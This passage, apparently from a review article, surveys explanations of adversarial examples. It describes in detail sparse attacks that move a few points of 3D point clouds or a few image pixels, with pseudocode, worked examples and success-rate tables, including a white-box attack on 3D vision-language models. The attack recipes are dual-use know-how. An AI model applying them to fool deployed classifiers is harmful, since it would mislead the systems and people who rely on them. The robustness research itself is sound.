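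On its own, the explanation predicts that models are vulnerable to dense perturbations. It is compatible with nudge attacks if a few weights are much larger than the rest, but it gives no reason to expect that.

#### Predictive features that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace the cause to the data. They argue that images contain patterns, such as faint textures that people ignore, that reliably go with the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training rewards whatever predicts the label, so a network learns to use these patterns alongside the shapes that people recognise. An attacker who reverses these patterns changes the model's output, while the picture looks the same to people.

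"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers perturbed images so that a network assigned them a wrong class, then relabelled each image with that class. A picture that a person would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help to predict the correct labels of ordinary images. Different networks trained on similar data can learn the same patterns, which could explain why attacks transfer between networks.

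The experiment shows that some adversarial perturbations contain useful patterns, but not that all of them do. Stevinson and colleagues, whose work on superposition is discussed below, produced adversarial examples in an artificial task where every input number is genuine evidence for one class and a simple rule determines the right answer. Those errors are hard to attribute to hidden patterns in the data.

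Whether this explanation predicts nudge attacks depends on the pattern. An attacker has to alter much of an image to reverse a texture that covers it, but may need to move only a few points when a class depends on one sharp corner of a shape. Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022) offer some support for the second possibility in *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*. They computed fourteen quantities for each point from the cloud alone, such as its distance from the centre and from the average of its neighbours. They then fitted a linear regression to predict from these quantities which points three networks depended on.

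Removing the points the regression picked out damaged the networks' accuracy much more than removing random points did. The regression also worked on a fourth network left out of the fitting. Naderi and colleagues conclude that vulnerable points are partly a property of the shape itself and not only of a flawed model or its training data. The result shows that different networks rely on similar points, but it does not cleanly separate the shape from the data. Networks trained on the same collection could also agree because of their shared training data.

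#### High-dimensional geometry

The geometric explanation does not depend on the type of network. It assumes that inputs are spread over a space with many dimensions and that the model gets a small but fixed share of them wrong. In many dimensions, any region with a noticeable share of the space lies close to almost everything else, a mathematical fact called concentration of measure. So most correctly classified inputs have a misclassified input nearby.

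If, for example, a model misclassifies 1 per cent of the points on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, at least half of all points on the sphere lie within about 0.042 of an error, wherever the errors are. The distance is small because a randomly chosen point's coordinate along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of only 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. The most extreme 1 per cent of points in that direction therefore start 2.33 standard deviations, or about 0.042, from the middle.

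Higham describes theorems of this type, which prove that adversarial examples are inevitable under suitable assumptions about the data. He also gives the main objection, that these assumptions may not hold. Natural images probably occupy a much smaller part of the space of all possible pixel values, so their intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which they vary) may be far below the number of pixels. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, the distance of 0.042 becomes about 0.5, or half the radius, which is no longer a small change.

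The distance on the sphere is an L2 distance, and it gives no indication of how many numbers change. A similar argument works for the number of altered elements. The standard test clouds consist of n = 1,024 points that a program draws independently from an object's surface. Suppose that a model misclassifies a share p of all the clouds that the program could draw from one object. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about independent quantities, then implies that for at least half of those clouds an attacker can cause an error by replacing no more than this many points:

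√(n ln(1/p) / 2) + √(n ln 2 / 2)

With p at 1 per cent, this comes to 67 points, or 6.5 per cent of the cloud. If the model is wrong on one cloud in a million, the number is still only 102. The replacement points can all lie on the object's surface, so the altered cloud need not contain outliers.

This bound means that any imperfect classifier of such clouds must have some sensitivity to sparse changes, whatever its architecture. It shows that a suitable choice of points exists, but not how an attacker could find it. It does not apply to an object that the model classifies correctly in every possible sampling. It also falls well short of explaining attacks that succeed with one point, for which PointNet's max pooling is a more specific reason.

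#### Superposition

The most recent explanation is that an attacker can exploit interference between the features a network represents. Here a feature is a concept, such as "has wheels", that the network represents by a direction in the space of its internal numbers. With d internal numbers, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than d features has to let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. An image classifier may, for example, compute scores for 1,000 classes from 512 internal numbers. Overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once, but each active feature still interferes by adding a little to the readings of the features it overlaps with.

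An invented network with six classes and two internal numbers illustrates how a small change can move a model's output. Each input number is the evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network represents the classes as six arrows of length 1 in a plane, 60 degrees apart. Because of this angle, neighbouring classes each add half their evidence to the other's score. Suppose class A has evidence of 0.50, its neighbour B has 0.45, and the other classes have none. A then scores 0.725 and B scores 0.700, so the network correctly returns A.

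An attacker now adds evidence of 0.10 for class C, the next arrow after B. C points partly in B's direction and partly away from A, so this adds 0.05 to B's score and subtracts 0.05 from A's. B wins by 0.750 to 0.675, although A still has the most evidence and C scores only 0.075. The attacker has altered only one element, which should have no bearing on the choice between A and B. With six internal numbers, the arrows could all be at right angles to one another, and the change would not have affected A's or B's score.

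Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack on networks of this kind. If W maps the input to the internal numbers and the vectors w_A and w_B give the directions for the two classes, the best perturbation under an L2 limit is proportional to Wᵀ(w_B − w_A). This is the first-order rule again, since that expression is the gradient of B's lead over A. Superposition is therefore compatible with near-linearity, and it gives a reason for the gradient to have nonzero entries where they should be zero.

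They trained such networks and attacked them with a standard gradient method. The perturbations pointed in almost the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. But a gradient attack on a linear network should find that direction whatever causes the gradient, so the agreement is weak evidence that superposition is the cause. The result on transfer is more informative. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

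Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples in general. They argue that the harm compounds because the unwanted features an attacker activates in one layer become inputs to the next. They also note that the mathematics that lets a network recover many overlapping features guarantees recovery only under random interference, not interference someone has chosen.

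The evidence for large networks is thinner. Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with an artificially narrow last stage and found that attacks on them showed the predicted structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, objects that this experiment measured only correlations between the pattern of the attacks and the interference in the final layer. The experiment did not recover the features of earlier layers, and the attack formula alone cannot show that superposition causes the weakness. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

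For nudge attacks, the formula identifies the element that does the most damage when changed, which can belong to a class that is neither the original answer nor the new one. Changing that element alone may not be enough to change the answer. In the six-class example, every gradient entry has an absolute value of 0.5 or 1, so the sensitivity is spread fairly evenly. The single change succeeded because the margin was only 0.025.

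## How nudge attacks on point clouds work and how often they succeed

A nudge attack on a point cloud requires the attacker to choose which points to move and where to put them. Zhao and colleagues give two methods for doing this. The first uses gradients, so the attacker must know the network's parameters. In the second, the attacker submits altered clouds and reads the class probabilities the network returns.

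### The gradient version

The gradient version has a selection pass, which finds the sensitive points, and an attack pass, which moves them.

In the selection pass, the attacker starts with the original cloud x and repeatedly adds the gradient of the loss:

x_δ ← x_δ + ∇J(θ, x_δ, y)

Every point can move, and after n steps the points that most affect the loss have usually moved furthest. The attacker selects the p largest displacements |x_δ − x|, where p is the point budget, and records them in a mask m, which has a 1 for each selected entry and a 0 for the rest.

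The attacker then returns to the original cloud and starts the attack pass:

x_δ ← x_δ + ε · sign(∇J(θ, x_δ, y)) · m

The mask sets the step to zero for every unselected point, so those points don't move. Each selected point moves by ε along each axis, in the positive or negative direction, and the attacker recomputes the gradient before the next step. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wrong class they want the model to predict and subtracts its gradient in both passes, which raises that class's probability.

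Here is an invented cloud of four points with one coordinate each, attacked with a budget of one point.

| Point | Original coordinate | After the selection pass | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.09 | 0.11 |

Point 2 moved furthest, so the attacker puts all four points back and moves only point 2 in the attack pass.

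Zhao and colleagues' pseudocode differs from this description in one line. It takes its threshold from the displacements, as their text does, but then compares the moved coordinates with that threshold. In the example, the threshold is 0.30, and the only coordinate that reaches it is point 1's 0.92. A program that followed the line literally would select point 1, which moved least. On a real cloud, it would select every point that lay far enough along a positive axis, however many there were. The researchers report exact point budgets, so their own program probably compared displacements, and the printed line is probably a slip.

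The attack pass resembles projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers that repeats the fast gradient sign step many times. After each step, projected gradient descent moves the input back into the permitted region, which for an L∞ limit means trimming any change that exceeds the limit. The nudge pseudocode uses a mask to limit how many points change, but it has no projection step, so a selected point can move any distance.

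In their one-point untargeted attack, Zhao and colleagues used 500 steps of 0.5, so a point could travel 250 units along each axis. On PointNet, the average distance was only 1.68, about what two steps along all three axes would produce. Most steps must have cancelled out or had no effect. One possible reason is that the moved point stopped supplying any of PointNet's maxima, which would make the point's gradient zero and stop it moving.

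They chose these settings by trying 54 combinations of step size and number of steps against PointNet on ModelNet10. Untargeted attacks with small budgets did best with long steps, and those with large budgets did best with short ones. The step of 0.5 was the longest they tried, so a longer one might have raised the one-point success rate.

Weaker settings can be enough when the attacker can move more points. In a separate test on DGCNN, the weakest attacker took ten steps of 0.05, so no point could move more than 0.5 along any axis. With more than 15 points, this attacker changed the model's answer for over 70 per cent of the shapes. Moving more than 20 points added little to the success of untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks usually needed the strongest settings, 200 steps of 0.5.

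### Differential evolution

The query-based version uses differential evolution, a general search method from 1997. It keeps a pool of candidate solutions and combines them to produce better ones. In a nudge attack, each candidate is a proposed change to the point cloud. The attacker applies it to the original cloud, submits the result to the network and computes a score from the probabilities the network returns. A candidate can score well by lowering the probability of the correct class in an untargeted attack, or by raising the probability of the chosen wrong class in a targeted one.

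Suppose an attacker has picked one point of a monitor shape and only needs to choose two of its coordinates. The pool has four candidates.

| Candidate | New position | Probability of "monitor" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.54 |
| B | (0.9, −0.4) | 0.47 |
| C | (−0.5, 0.8) | 0.52 |
| D | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.50 |

The best candidate so far is B. To look for an improvement on A, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

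1. It draws two candidates at random, say D and C, and subtracts C from D, which gives (0.9, −1.4).
2. It multiplies the difference by a fixed factor, here 0.5, and adds it to B. The result is (1.35, −1.1).
3. For each coordinate, it decides at random whether to take the new value or keep A's. If it takes the new first coordinate and keeps A's second, the trial position is (1.35, 0.1).
4. The attacker queries the network with the point in that position. If the probability of "monitor" is 0.44, the trial replaces A. If it is above 0.54, A stays in the pool.

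The algorithm does the same for B, C and D, and the four survivors form the next pool. The attack succeeds when another class becomes more probable than "monitor".

The subtraction adjusts the search's step size automatically. While the candidates are far apart, their differences are large, so the search takes large steps. As the candidates gather around a good position, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Because the method doesn't compute gradients, it can also find moves for a point whose gradient is zero. The gradient version's selection pass would be unlikely to pick such a point.

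Zhao and colleagues used a pool of 100 candidates and ten rounds. If the attacker scores each candidate once, the attack takes about 1,100 queries per shape. A larger pool made the attack more successful, while extra rounds helped only slightly.

They mostly describe this attack as grey-box, because the attacker sees the class probabilities but not the network's parameters. Naderi and Bajić would call it black-box, since they reserve "grey-box" for attackers who know part of the network's architecture or parameters. An attacker who cannot query the network at all (the blind black-box case) can still reuse clouds made against another network.

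### Success rates in the 2020 tests

Zhao and colleagues trained PointNet and DGCNN on ModelNet10 and on ModelNet40, which has 9,843 training shapes and 2,468 test shapes in 40 classes. Before any attack, the four trained networks classified between 89 and 94 per cent of the test shapes correctly. The researchers averaged their results over 256 test clouds unless they state otherwise. For targeted attacks, they picked the target at random from the wrong classes.

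The table gives the success rates in per cent. The networks had no defence and received the altered coordinates directly, not through a sensor.

| Attack | Points | PointNet, ModelNet10 | PointNet, ModelNet40 | DGCNN, ModelNet10 | DGCNN, ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, gradient | 1 | 12 | 25 | 35 | 37 |
| | 10 | 38 | 62 | 92 | 90 |
| | 150 | 82 | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| Untargeted, query-based | 1 | 21 | 33 | 80 | 66 |
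| | 10 | 39 | 63 | 95 | 87 |
| | 150 | 67 | 89 | 100 | 97 |
| Targeted, gradient | 1 | 6 | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| | 10 | 16 | 36 | 67 | 70 |
| | 150 | 24 | 43 | 81 | 85 |
| Targeted, query-based | 1 | 11 | 20 | 41 | 18 |
| | 10 | 14 | 38 | 63 | 49 |
| | 150 | 34 | 66 | 73 | 79 |

In the researchers' summary, untargeted attacks succeeded 12 to 80 per cent of the time with one point and 37 to 95 per cent with ten, including in tests on room scans. Targeted attacks on single objects succeeded 4 to 41 per cent of the time with one point and 14 to 70 per cent with ten. Against PointNet on ModelNet10, even attacks with 150 points produced the chosen answer for only 24 or 34 per cent of shapes, depending on the method.

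A rate measured on 256 clouds has a margin of error of up to about six percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The difference between 35 and 37 per cent for the one-point gradient attack on DGCNN is therefore too small to be meaningful. The untargeted query-based rates are probably less precise, because each unrounded rate matches a whole number of clouds out of 101; 80.19 per cent, for example, corresponds to 81 clouds. If the sample was that small, the margin of error is up to about ten points.

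The largest gap between the two methods came in single-point attacks on DGCNN, where the query-based attack changed the network's answer for 80.19 per cent of the ModelNet10 shapes and the gradient attack for 35.38 per cent. Sampling error can't explain this difference. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can also query it, and so can do at least as well as the query-based attack. The lower figure therefore results from a poor search and understates the network's weakness.

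The query-based attack did better in all eight one-point comparisons in the table. One likely reason is that the gradient version fixes its choice of point after the selection pass. The point that matters most near its original position may not do the most damage when moved further away, and with a budget of one, no second point can make up for a bad choice. Differential evolution can compare many moves before choosing one.

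With 150 points, the gradient version succeeded more often than the search in the untargeted attacks on PointNet, with rates of 82 against 67 per cent on ModelNet10 and 97 against 89 per cent on ModelNet40. With that many points, the search has to set several hundred numbers and can try very few of the possible combinations in 1,100 queries, while a gradient gives the direction in which to change every number at once.

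### Comparison with random noise

Zhao and colleagues tested PointNet on ModelNet40 with random noise, trying to match the noise's L2 to the attack's. The next table gives the full results.

| Points | Success, random noise | Success, gradient attack | L2, random noise | L2, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.01% | 25.00% | 1.64 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 18.02% | 61.65% | 3.42 | 2.13 |
| 150 | 18.34% | 97.42% | 5.19 | 5.29 |

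The match is close except for ten points, where the noise was 60 per cent longer.

Moving 150 random points instead of ten hardly raised the success rate, while the same increase raised the attack's rate by 36 percentage points. So for PointNet, the number of displaced points matters much less than which points move and in which direction. With 150 points, the attack also succeeded slightly more often than the older one, which changed 1,003 points and succeeded on 95.77 per cent of the shapes.

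The attack's advantage of 13 percentage points for a single point is less certain, because with samples of 256 the true advantage could be from about 6 to 20 percentage points.

The noise test covers only one of the four combinations of network and collection. On ModelNet10, the one-point gradient attack changed PointNet's answer for 12.30 per cent of the shapes, almost the same as the rate for random noise on ModelNet40. Without a noise test on ModelNet10, it is impossible to tell how much of the 12.30 per cent is due to the attack. The noise test also doesn't suit the query-based attack, which tries about 1,100 alterations per shape and keeps the best. A fair comparison would give random displacement the same number of attempts.

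### Room scans

Zhao and colleagues also tested the gradient version on segmentation, where a network labels each point instead of the whole cloud. They used the Stanford 3D Large-Scale Indoor Spaces collection (S3DIS), which covers 271 rooms in six areas and has 13 labels. The researchers trained on five areas, tested on the sixth, and sampled 4,096 points from each scan. They ran this test on 128 samples because their computing facilities were limited.

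| Points moved | Accuracy, PointNet | Accuracy, DGCNN | Untargeted success, PointNet | Untargeted success, DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.72% | 86.90% | – | – |
| 1 | 58.04% | 63.08% | 26.82% | 32.69% |
| 10 | 48.11% | 42.23% | 36.82% | 54.73% |
| 150 | 48.07% | 38.86% | 37.03% | 58.13% |

The success rate here presumably counts changed labels, since each scan has thousands of them. Moving one point in 4,096 lowered DGCNN's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, so it changed the labels of many other points. This can happen because both networks label each point using its own features and a summary of the whole scan, so a point that changes the summary can affect every label.

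PointNet lost less accuracy, partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Moving one point changed 27 per cent of its labels but reduced its accuracy by only 6 percentage points, so many of the labels that changed must have been wrong already.

Targeted attacks succeeded 20 to 25 per cent of the time with one point and 35 to 39 per cent with ten. On both networks, the first ten points caused most of the damage, as in the untargeted attacks on DGCNN's object classifiers.

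### Searching for the fewest points

Zhao and colleagues fixed the budget and measured the success rate. Kim and colleagues left the budget open and let the search reduce it. They gave each point a switch that decides whether the point may move. Finding the smallest set of switches exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they let each switch take any value between 0 and 1 and minimised

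λ₁ · (sum of the switches) + λ₂ · D(P, P′) + h(P′)

D is the distance between the original cloud P and the altered cloud P′. The last term, h, is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, or zero once that difference is negative. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the search favours moving few points and moving them short distances over changing the label quickly. After 250 steps, only points whose switch is exactly zero stay fixed.

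The attack, which fooled PointNet 89 per cent of the time with an average of 36 points, also worked on other networks. It fooled PointNet++ on 89 per cent of the ModelNet40 shapes with 59 points, and SpiderCNN, a convolutional network for point clouds, on 90 per cent with 57. PointASNL, which was designed to cope with noisy points, was more resistant, at 72 per cent with 45 points. The attack's success does not depend on clean computer-generated shapes, since it also fooled PointNet on 92 per cent of scans of real objects, which contain background and missing parts, with 34 points.

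About half of the points this search selected were critical points, but an attacker can't rely on choosing critical points alone. Kim and colleagues adapted an earlier method that does this, and it succeeded on only 19 per cent of the shapes, moving 50 points on average. The comparison with their own attack is not quite fair, because the adapted method's Hausdorff distance was about half as large.

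### One point, with a better search

Tan and Kotthaus limited their attack to one point, as Zhao and colleagues had in their smallest test, but succeeded far more often. On ModelNet40, their attack changed PointNet's answer for 98.7 per cent of the shapes, PointNet++'s for 99.1 per cent and DGCNN's for 90.9 per cent. They attacked only shapes that the network had classified correctly, drawn from 25 test shapes per class. On ShapeNet, another collection of objects, the success rate against PointNet was 95.1 per cent.

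The attack ranks the points by integrated gradients and moves the highest-ranked point to lower the network's score for the original class. Every 25 steps, it checks whether the score is still falling. If not, it gives the point a random push and continues.

Both parts of the search matter. On PointNet, the success rate was 56.1 per cent without the random pushes, and 82.5 per cent with the pushes but with ordinary gradients used to choose the point. The full search reached 99 per cent on the same network, so the difference between 56 and 99 per cent comes entirely from the attack.

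This is the best reason not to treat the 25 per cent success rate that Zhao and colleagues found as a measure of PointNet's weakness. A success rate is only a lower bound on the share of shapes for which a successful move exists. If the two PointNets were similar, Zhao and colleagues' query-based attack, which reached 33 per cent, also fell well short of that share.

Targeted attacks with a single point remained difficult. Tan and Kotthaus succeeded on 58.5 per cent of the shapes when they aimed for the class with the second-highest score, on 20.9 per cent when they chose the class at random and on 6.3 per cent when they aimed for the class with the lowest score. This fits the geometric argument that a distant class is harder to reach. A second version of their attack starts with one point and adds another after each failure. It reached the lowest-scoring class for 99 per cent of the shapes,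 using an average of 13 points. Its untargeted form fooled PointNet on every shape, although the average number of points it needed is two in one of their tables and six in another.

They also tested how much of the weakness comes from PointNet's max pooling, which lets one extreme point supply many of the network's features. They replaced max pooling with other ways of combining the points and repeated the one-point attack.

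| Pooling | Accuracy before the attack | Success of the one-point attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 98.7% |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% |

The results support the explanation, since a single extreme value has little influence on a median. However, the more resistant networks were also less accurate, and every test used the same attack settings. An attack designed for median pooling might succeed more often.

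How far the attack can move a point also matters, and a point's coordinates have no natural limit like the range of grey values in an image. When Tan and Kotthaus applied the method to a network that reads handwritten digits, changing one pixel within the normal grey range worked on 1.2 per cent of the images. The rate rose to 51.7 per cent when they let the pixel take values outside that range.

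### Newer attacks and newer networks

More recent attacks don't need to move one point a long way or move many points. The strongest results come from *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which looked for groups of points that do more damage together than separately. The first-order rule cannot identify these groups because it treats each point's effect as independent of the others. The attack therefore uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient at one point changes when another point moves.

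The attack first ranks all points by the size of their gradient and keeps 256 candidates. It then builds a group by adding one candidate at a time. It can add a candidate if the loss still curves upwards in every direction the group can move, with a tiny tolerance for numerical error. Finally, an optimiser moves the whole group to change the label while keeping the distance small.

The method changed the answer for every test shape on all four networks. On ModelNet40, it needed an average of 34 points for PointNet and 62 for DGCNN. It needed 52 for Point Transformer, a 2021 network that learns how much weight to give each point's neighbours, and 49 for Mamba3D, a 2024 network that processes the cloud as a sequence. The numbers for scans of real objects were almost the same. In these tests, the two newer networks were harder to fool than PointNet but no harder than DGCNN, which dates from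 2018. Kim and colleagues also found PointNet more fragile than DGCNN.

The older minimal attack by Kim and colleagues did much worse on the newer networks when Tang and colleagues ran it for comparison. It succeeded on 55 per cent of the shapes with 207 points on Point Transformer, and on 73 per cent with 74 points on Mamba3D. Point Transformer would have looked fairly robust if tested only with the older attack.

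The next table compares untargeted attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40. The groups trained their own networks and did not all scale the shapes the same way, so the distances are only roughly comparable.

| Attack | Points moved | Success | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, gradient | 1 | 25% | not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues, query-based | 1 | 33% | not reported |
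| Tan and Kotthaus | 1 | 98.7% | 0.85 |
| Tang and colleagues | 2 | 87.8% | 0.061 |
| Zhao and colleagues, gradient | 10 | 62% | not reported |
| Tang and colleagues | 10 | 98.7% | 0.019 |
| Kim and colleagues | 36 | 89.4% | 0.019 |
| Tang and colleagues | 34 | 100% | 0.003 |

The 2025 attack outperformed the 2020 minimal attack at about the same Hausdorff distance, using ten points, fewer than a third as many as the earlier attack. PointNet's design is from 2016, so most of the improvement probably comes from better attacks rather than weaker networks.

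It is less clear that cooperation between points explains the improvement. Tang and colleagues call perturbations cooperative if the loss at their weighted average is higher than the weighted average of their separate losses, and state that upward curvature guarantees this. Jensen's inequality, which they rely on, implies the opposite. The attack minimises its loss, so a lower joint loss would still help the attacker, and the selection rule may work for that reason. But they report no run that uses the same optimiser on points chosen by gradient size alone. Their optimiser also took up to 5,000 steps per shape, against 250 for Kim and colleagues, so extra computation could account for part of the gain.

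Some recent attacks that researchers call sparse are not nudge attacks in the strict sense. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification (2025)* describes an attack that divides the points into random subsets, tries a gradient step on various combinations of them, and keeps the combination that best balances damage and distortion. Each step moves only the selected subsets, but the selection can change from step to step, so the finished cloud may differ from the original at many points.

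For large pretrained models, the evidence on few-point changes is indirect. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu and Cheung (2026) attacked PointLLM and GPT4Point, which take a point cloud and describe the object in words. Both models use a transformer, Point-BERT, to convert the cloud into a form that a language model can process. Liu and Cheung knew the parameters and altered each cloud so that its converted version differed as much as possible from the original's. GPT-4 then scored each description from 0 to 100 by how many of its attributes matched the correct description.

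The attack lowered GPT4Point's average score from 48.4 to 9.9, and PointLLM's from 46.6 to 26.4. Making the models describe an object the attacker chose was harder. The best targeted attack raised the score for matching the chosen description from 4.2 to 27.7 on GPT4Point, and from 4.0 to 9.6 on PointLLM.

Pretraining on large collections therefore did not protect these two models from a white-box attacker. But Liu and Cheung moved whole regions, spreading each change smoothly over neighbouring points to keep the surface plausible, so their results do not show how many points an attacker would need to move. Point-BERT divides a cloud into small patches and summarises each with a miniature PointNet that uses max pooling, so one moved point could dominate its patch's summary. However, the transformer also receives the summaries of all the other patches, which may limit the point's effect on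 the final description.

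## Attacks that change a few pixels of an image

Researchers attacked images by changing a few pixels before they tried changing a few points in a point cloud. Zhao and colleagues adapted their query-based nudge attack from one that alters a single pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels, so each has as many pixels as a standard test cloud has points (1,024). Researchers have tested the image attacks much more, including on models trained to resist attack.

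### Why the fewest pixels are hard to find

An attacker who wants to change as few pixels as possible cannot follow the gradient of the number of changed pixels. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing a pixel by 0.001 adds one to the count, and so does changing it by 0.9. The count is flat except for a jump at zero change, so its gradient doesn't show how to reduce it.

Trying every combination is not feasible either. There are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 pixels out of 1,024, even before choosing any colours. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the inputs grow. Only the one-pixel case is small enough to search directly. If the attacker tries only extreme colours, with red, green and blue each at its minimum or maximum, there are 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 candidates.

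### Ranking the pixels

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues described an attack that ranks pixels using how fast each class's score changes with each input value, then alters the highest-ranked pixels. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, show an example that alters about 4 per cent of the pixels, and say that people can easily see such changes.

A ranking of pixels can go out of date as soon as the attacker changes one, because the gradient changes too. GreedyPixel, an attack from 2025, ranks the pixels only once, on the original image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares it with other recent attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. With five pixels, the network still classified 61 per cent of the test images correctly under GreedyPixel, but only about 6 per cent under the best attacks.

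### The one-pixel attack

Su and colleagues used differential evolution, the search method that Zhao and colleagues later applied to points. Each candidate has five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. Su and colleagues tested three networks on 500 images from the original CIFAR-10 test set and 500 from a noisier version that the competition site Kaggle distributes. The table gives the untargeted success rates in per cent.

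| Network | Original images | Kaggle images | Kaggle images, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 22.6 | 68.7 | 49.7 |
| Network in Network | 35.2 | 72.9 | 41.7 |
| VGG16 | 31.4 | 63.5 | 15.6 |

The original images give a better estimate of the success rate because the Kaggle set contains blurred, rotated and clipped pictures, some with bad pixels already in them, and Su and colleagues did not exclude pictures that the networks already misclassified. However, the much higher Kaggle figures are the ones widely cited. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), for example, gives the success rate as 70.97 per cent.

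The last column shows how often repeated random changes succeed. They achieve most of the attack's success rate on the all-convolutional network, but only a quarter of it on VGG16. Su and colleagues describe this baseline both as 100 attempts per image and as having the same budget as the attack, so it is unclear how fair the comparison is.

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, changing one pixel in each of 150 images fooled AlexNet on 16 per cent of them. AlexNet was only 57 per cent accurate before the attack, and its average confidence in the wrong answers the attack produced was 23 per cent, so many of these images were probably already close to a decision boundary.

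Su and colleagues' results on the original CIFAR-10 images don't support their conclusion that one pixel is enough for most natural images. In their comparison, changing one pixel fooled two of the networks on 31 and 35 per cent of images, while an earlier attack that changed about 30 pixels fooled both on 98 per cent.

Su and colleagues' other conclusion is better supported. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples by many tiny effects that add up, but that cannot be the whole explanation if changing a single pixel is sometimes enough. The pixel does have to change a lot. On the Kaggle images, each of its colour values changed by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of 255.

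### A smooth substitute for the count

SparseFool, from 2019, avoids the difficult search by treating the decision boundary near the image as flat. If the boundary were flat, an attacker could change the most influential value as far as its range allows, then the next, until the image crossed it. The method does badly where the boundary curves. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 model that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), it succeeded on 19 per cent of the images by changing at most 50 values.

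Their own attack, σ-zero, succeeded on 95 per cent of them. It replaces the count with a smooth function of the perturbation r:

r₁² / (r₁² + σ) + r₂² / (r₂² + σ) + … + rₙ² / (rₙ² + σ)

With σ at 0.001, the paper's value, a small change of 0.01 contributes 0.0001 / 0.0011, or 0.09. A large change of 0.5 contributes 0.25 / 0.251, or 0.996, almost the full count of one. The slope of the function is about 16.5 at the small change and 0.016 at the large one. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore pushes small changes towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged.

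The substitute can still be misleading, since eleven changes of 0.01 count as much as one large change. When Cinà and colleagues used it alone, the attack altered every value slightly. They therefore set every change below a threshold to zero after each step. The attack raises the threshold to remove more changes while the image fools the model, and lowers it otherwise.

Cinà and colleagues report a median of 5 changed colour values on an ordinary ImageNet network, ResNet-18, and 11 out of 3,072 on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Each pixel has three colour values, so 11 changed values could belong to anywhere from 4 to 11 pixels. If the model already misclassifies an image, they count it as a successful attack with no changes, which lowers the median.

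### Random search

Sparse-RS, from 2022, uses random search instead of gradients. It starts with a random set of pixels in random extreme colours. At each step, it swaps some of them for other random pixels and keeps the new set only if the model's loss moves in the attacker's favour.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calculates how much rejecting bad swaps speeds up the search. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels help the attacker, who may alter 20 and needs 10 helpful ones among them. If the attacker accepts every swap and has no information about which pixels help, at most about one step in 70 million succeeds, whereas keeping only improvements shortens the search to about 300 steps. The calculation assumes that each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, regardless of which other pixels are altered.

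With 10,000 queries per image, Sparse-RS cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the test images to 6.8 per cent when it could change five pixels, and to 0.1 per cent when it could change ten.

### The strongest results so far

Until recently, the standard test was sparse-AutoAttack, which runs Sparse-RS and two gradient attacks on each image and counts a success if any of the three fools the model. The 2026 comparison introduces a single attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), that matches or beats this combination in most tests with less than half the computation.

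GRS keeps the swap-and-check procedure of Sparse-RS but uses the gradient to propose better swaps. It is more likely to add pixels with a large predicted effect to the set and to remove those that contribute little. The sign of the gradient determines each new pixel's colour. The attack then computes the real margin and keeps the swap only if the margin has fallen.

The check is necessary because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of fully changing a pixel's colour. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On two of the ImageNet models, changing the pixels with the largest predicted effects raised the margin on average instead of lowering it. The gradient's sign was more useful. On the nine CIFAR-10 models, using it to choose among the eight extreme colours gave the best one 26 to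 36 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. When the researchers made GRS accept every swap, the models' accuracy under attack was 9 to 29 percentage points higher.

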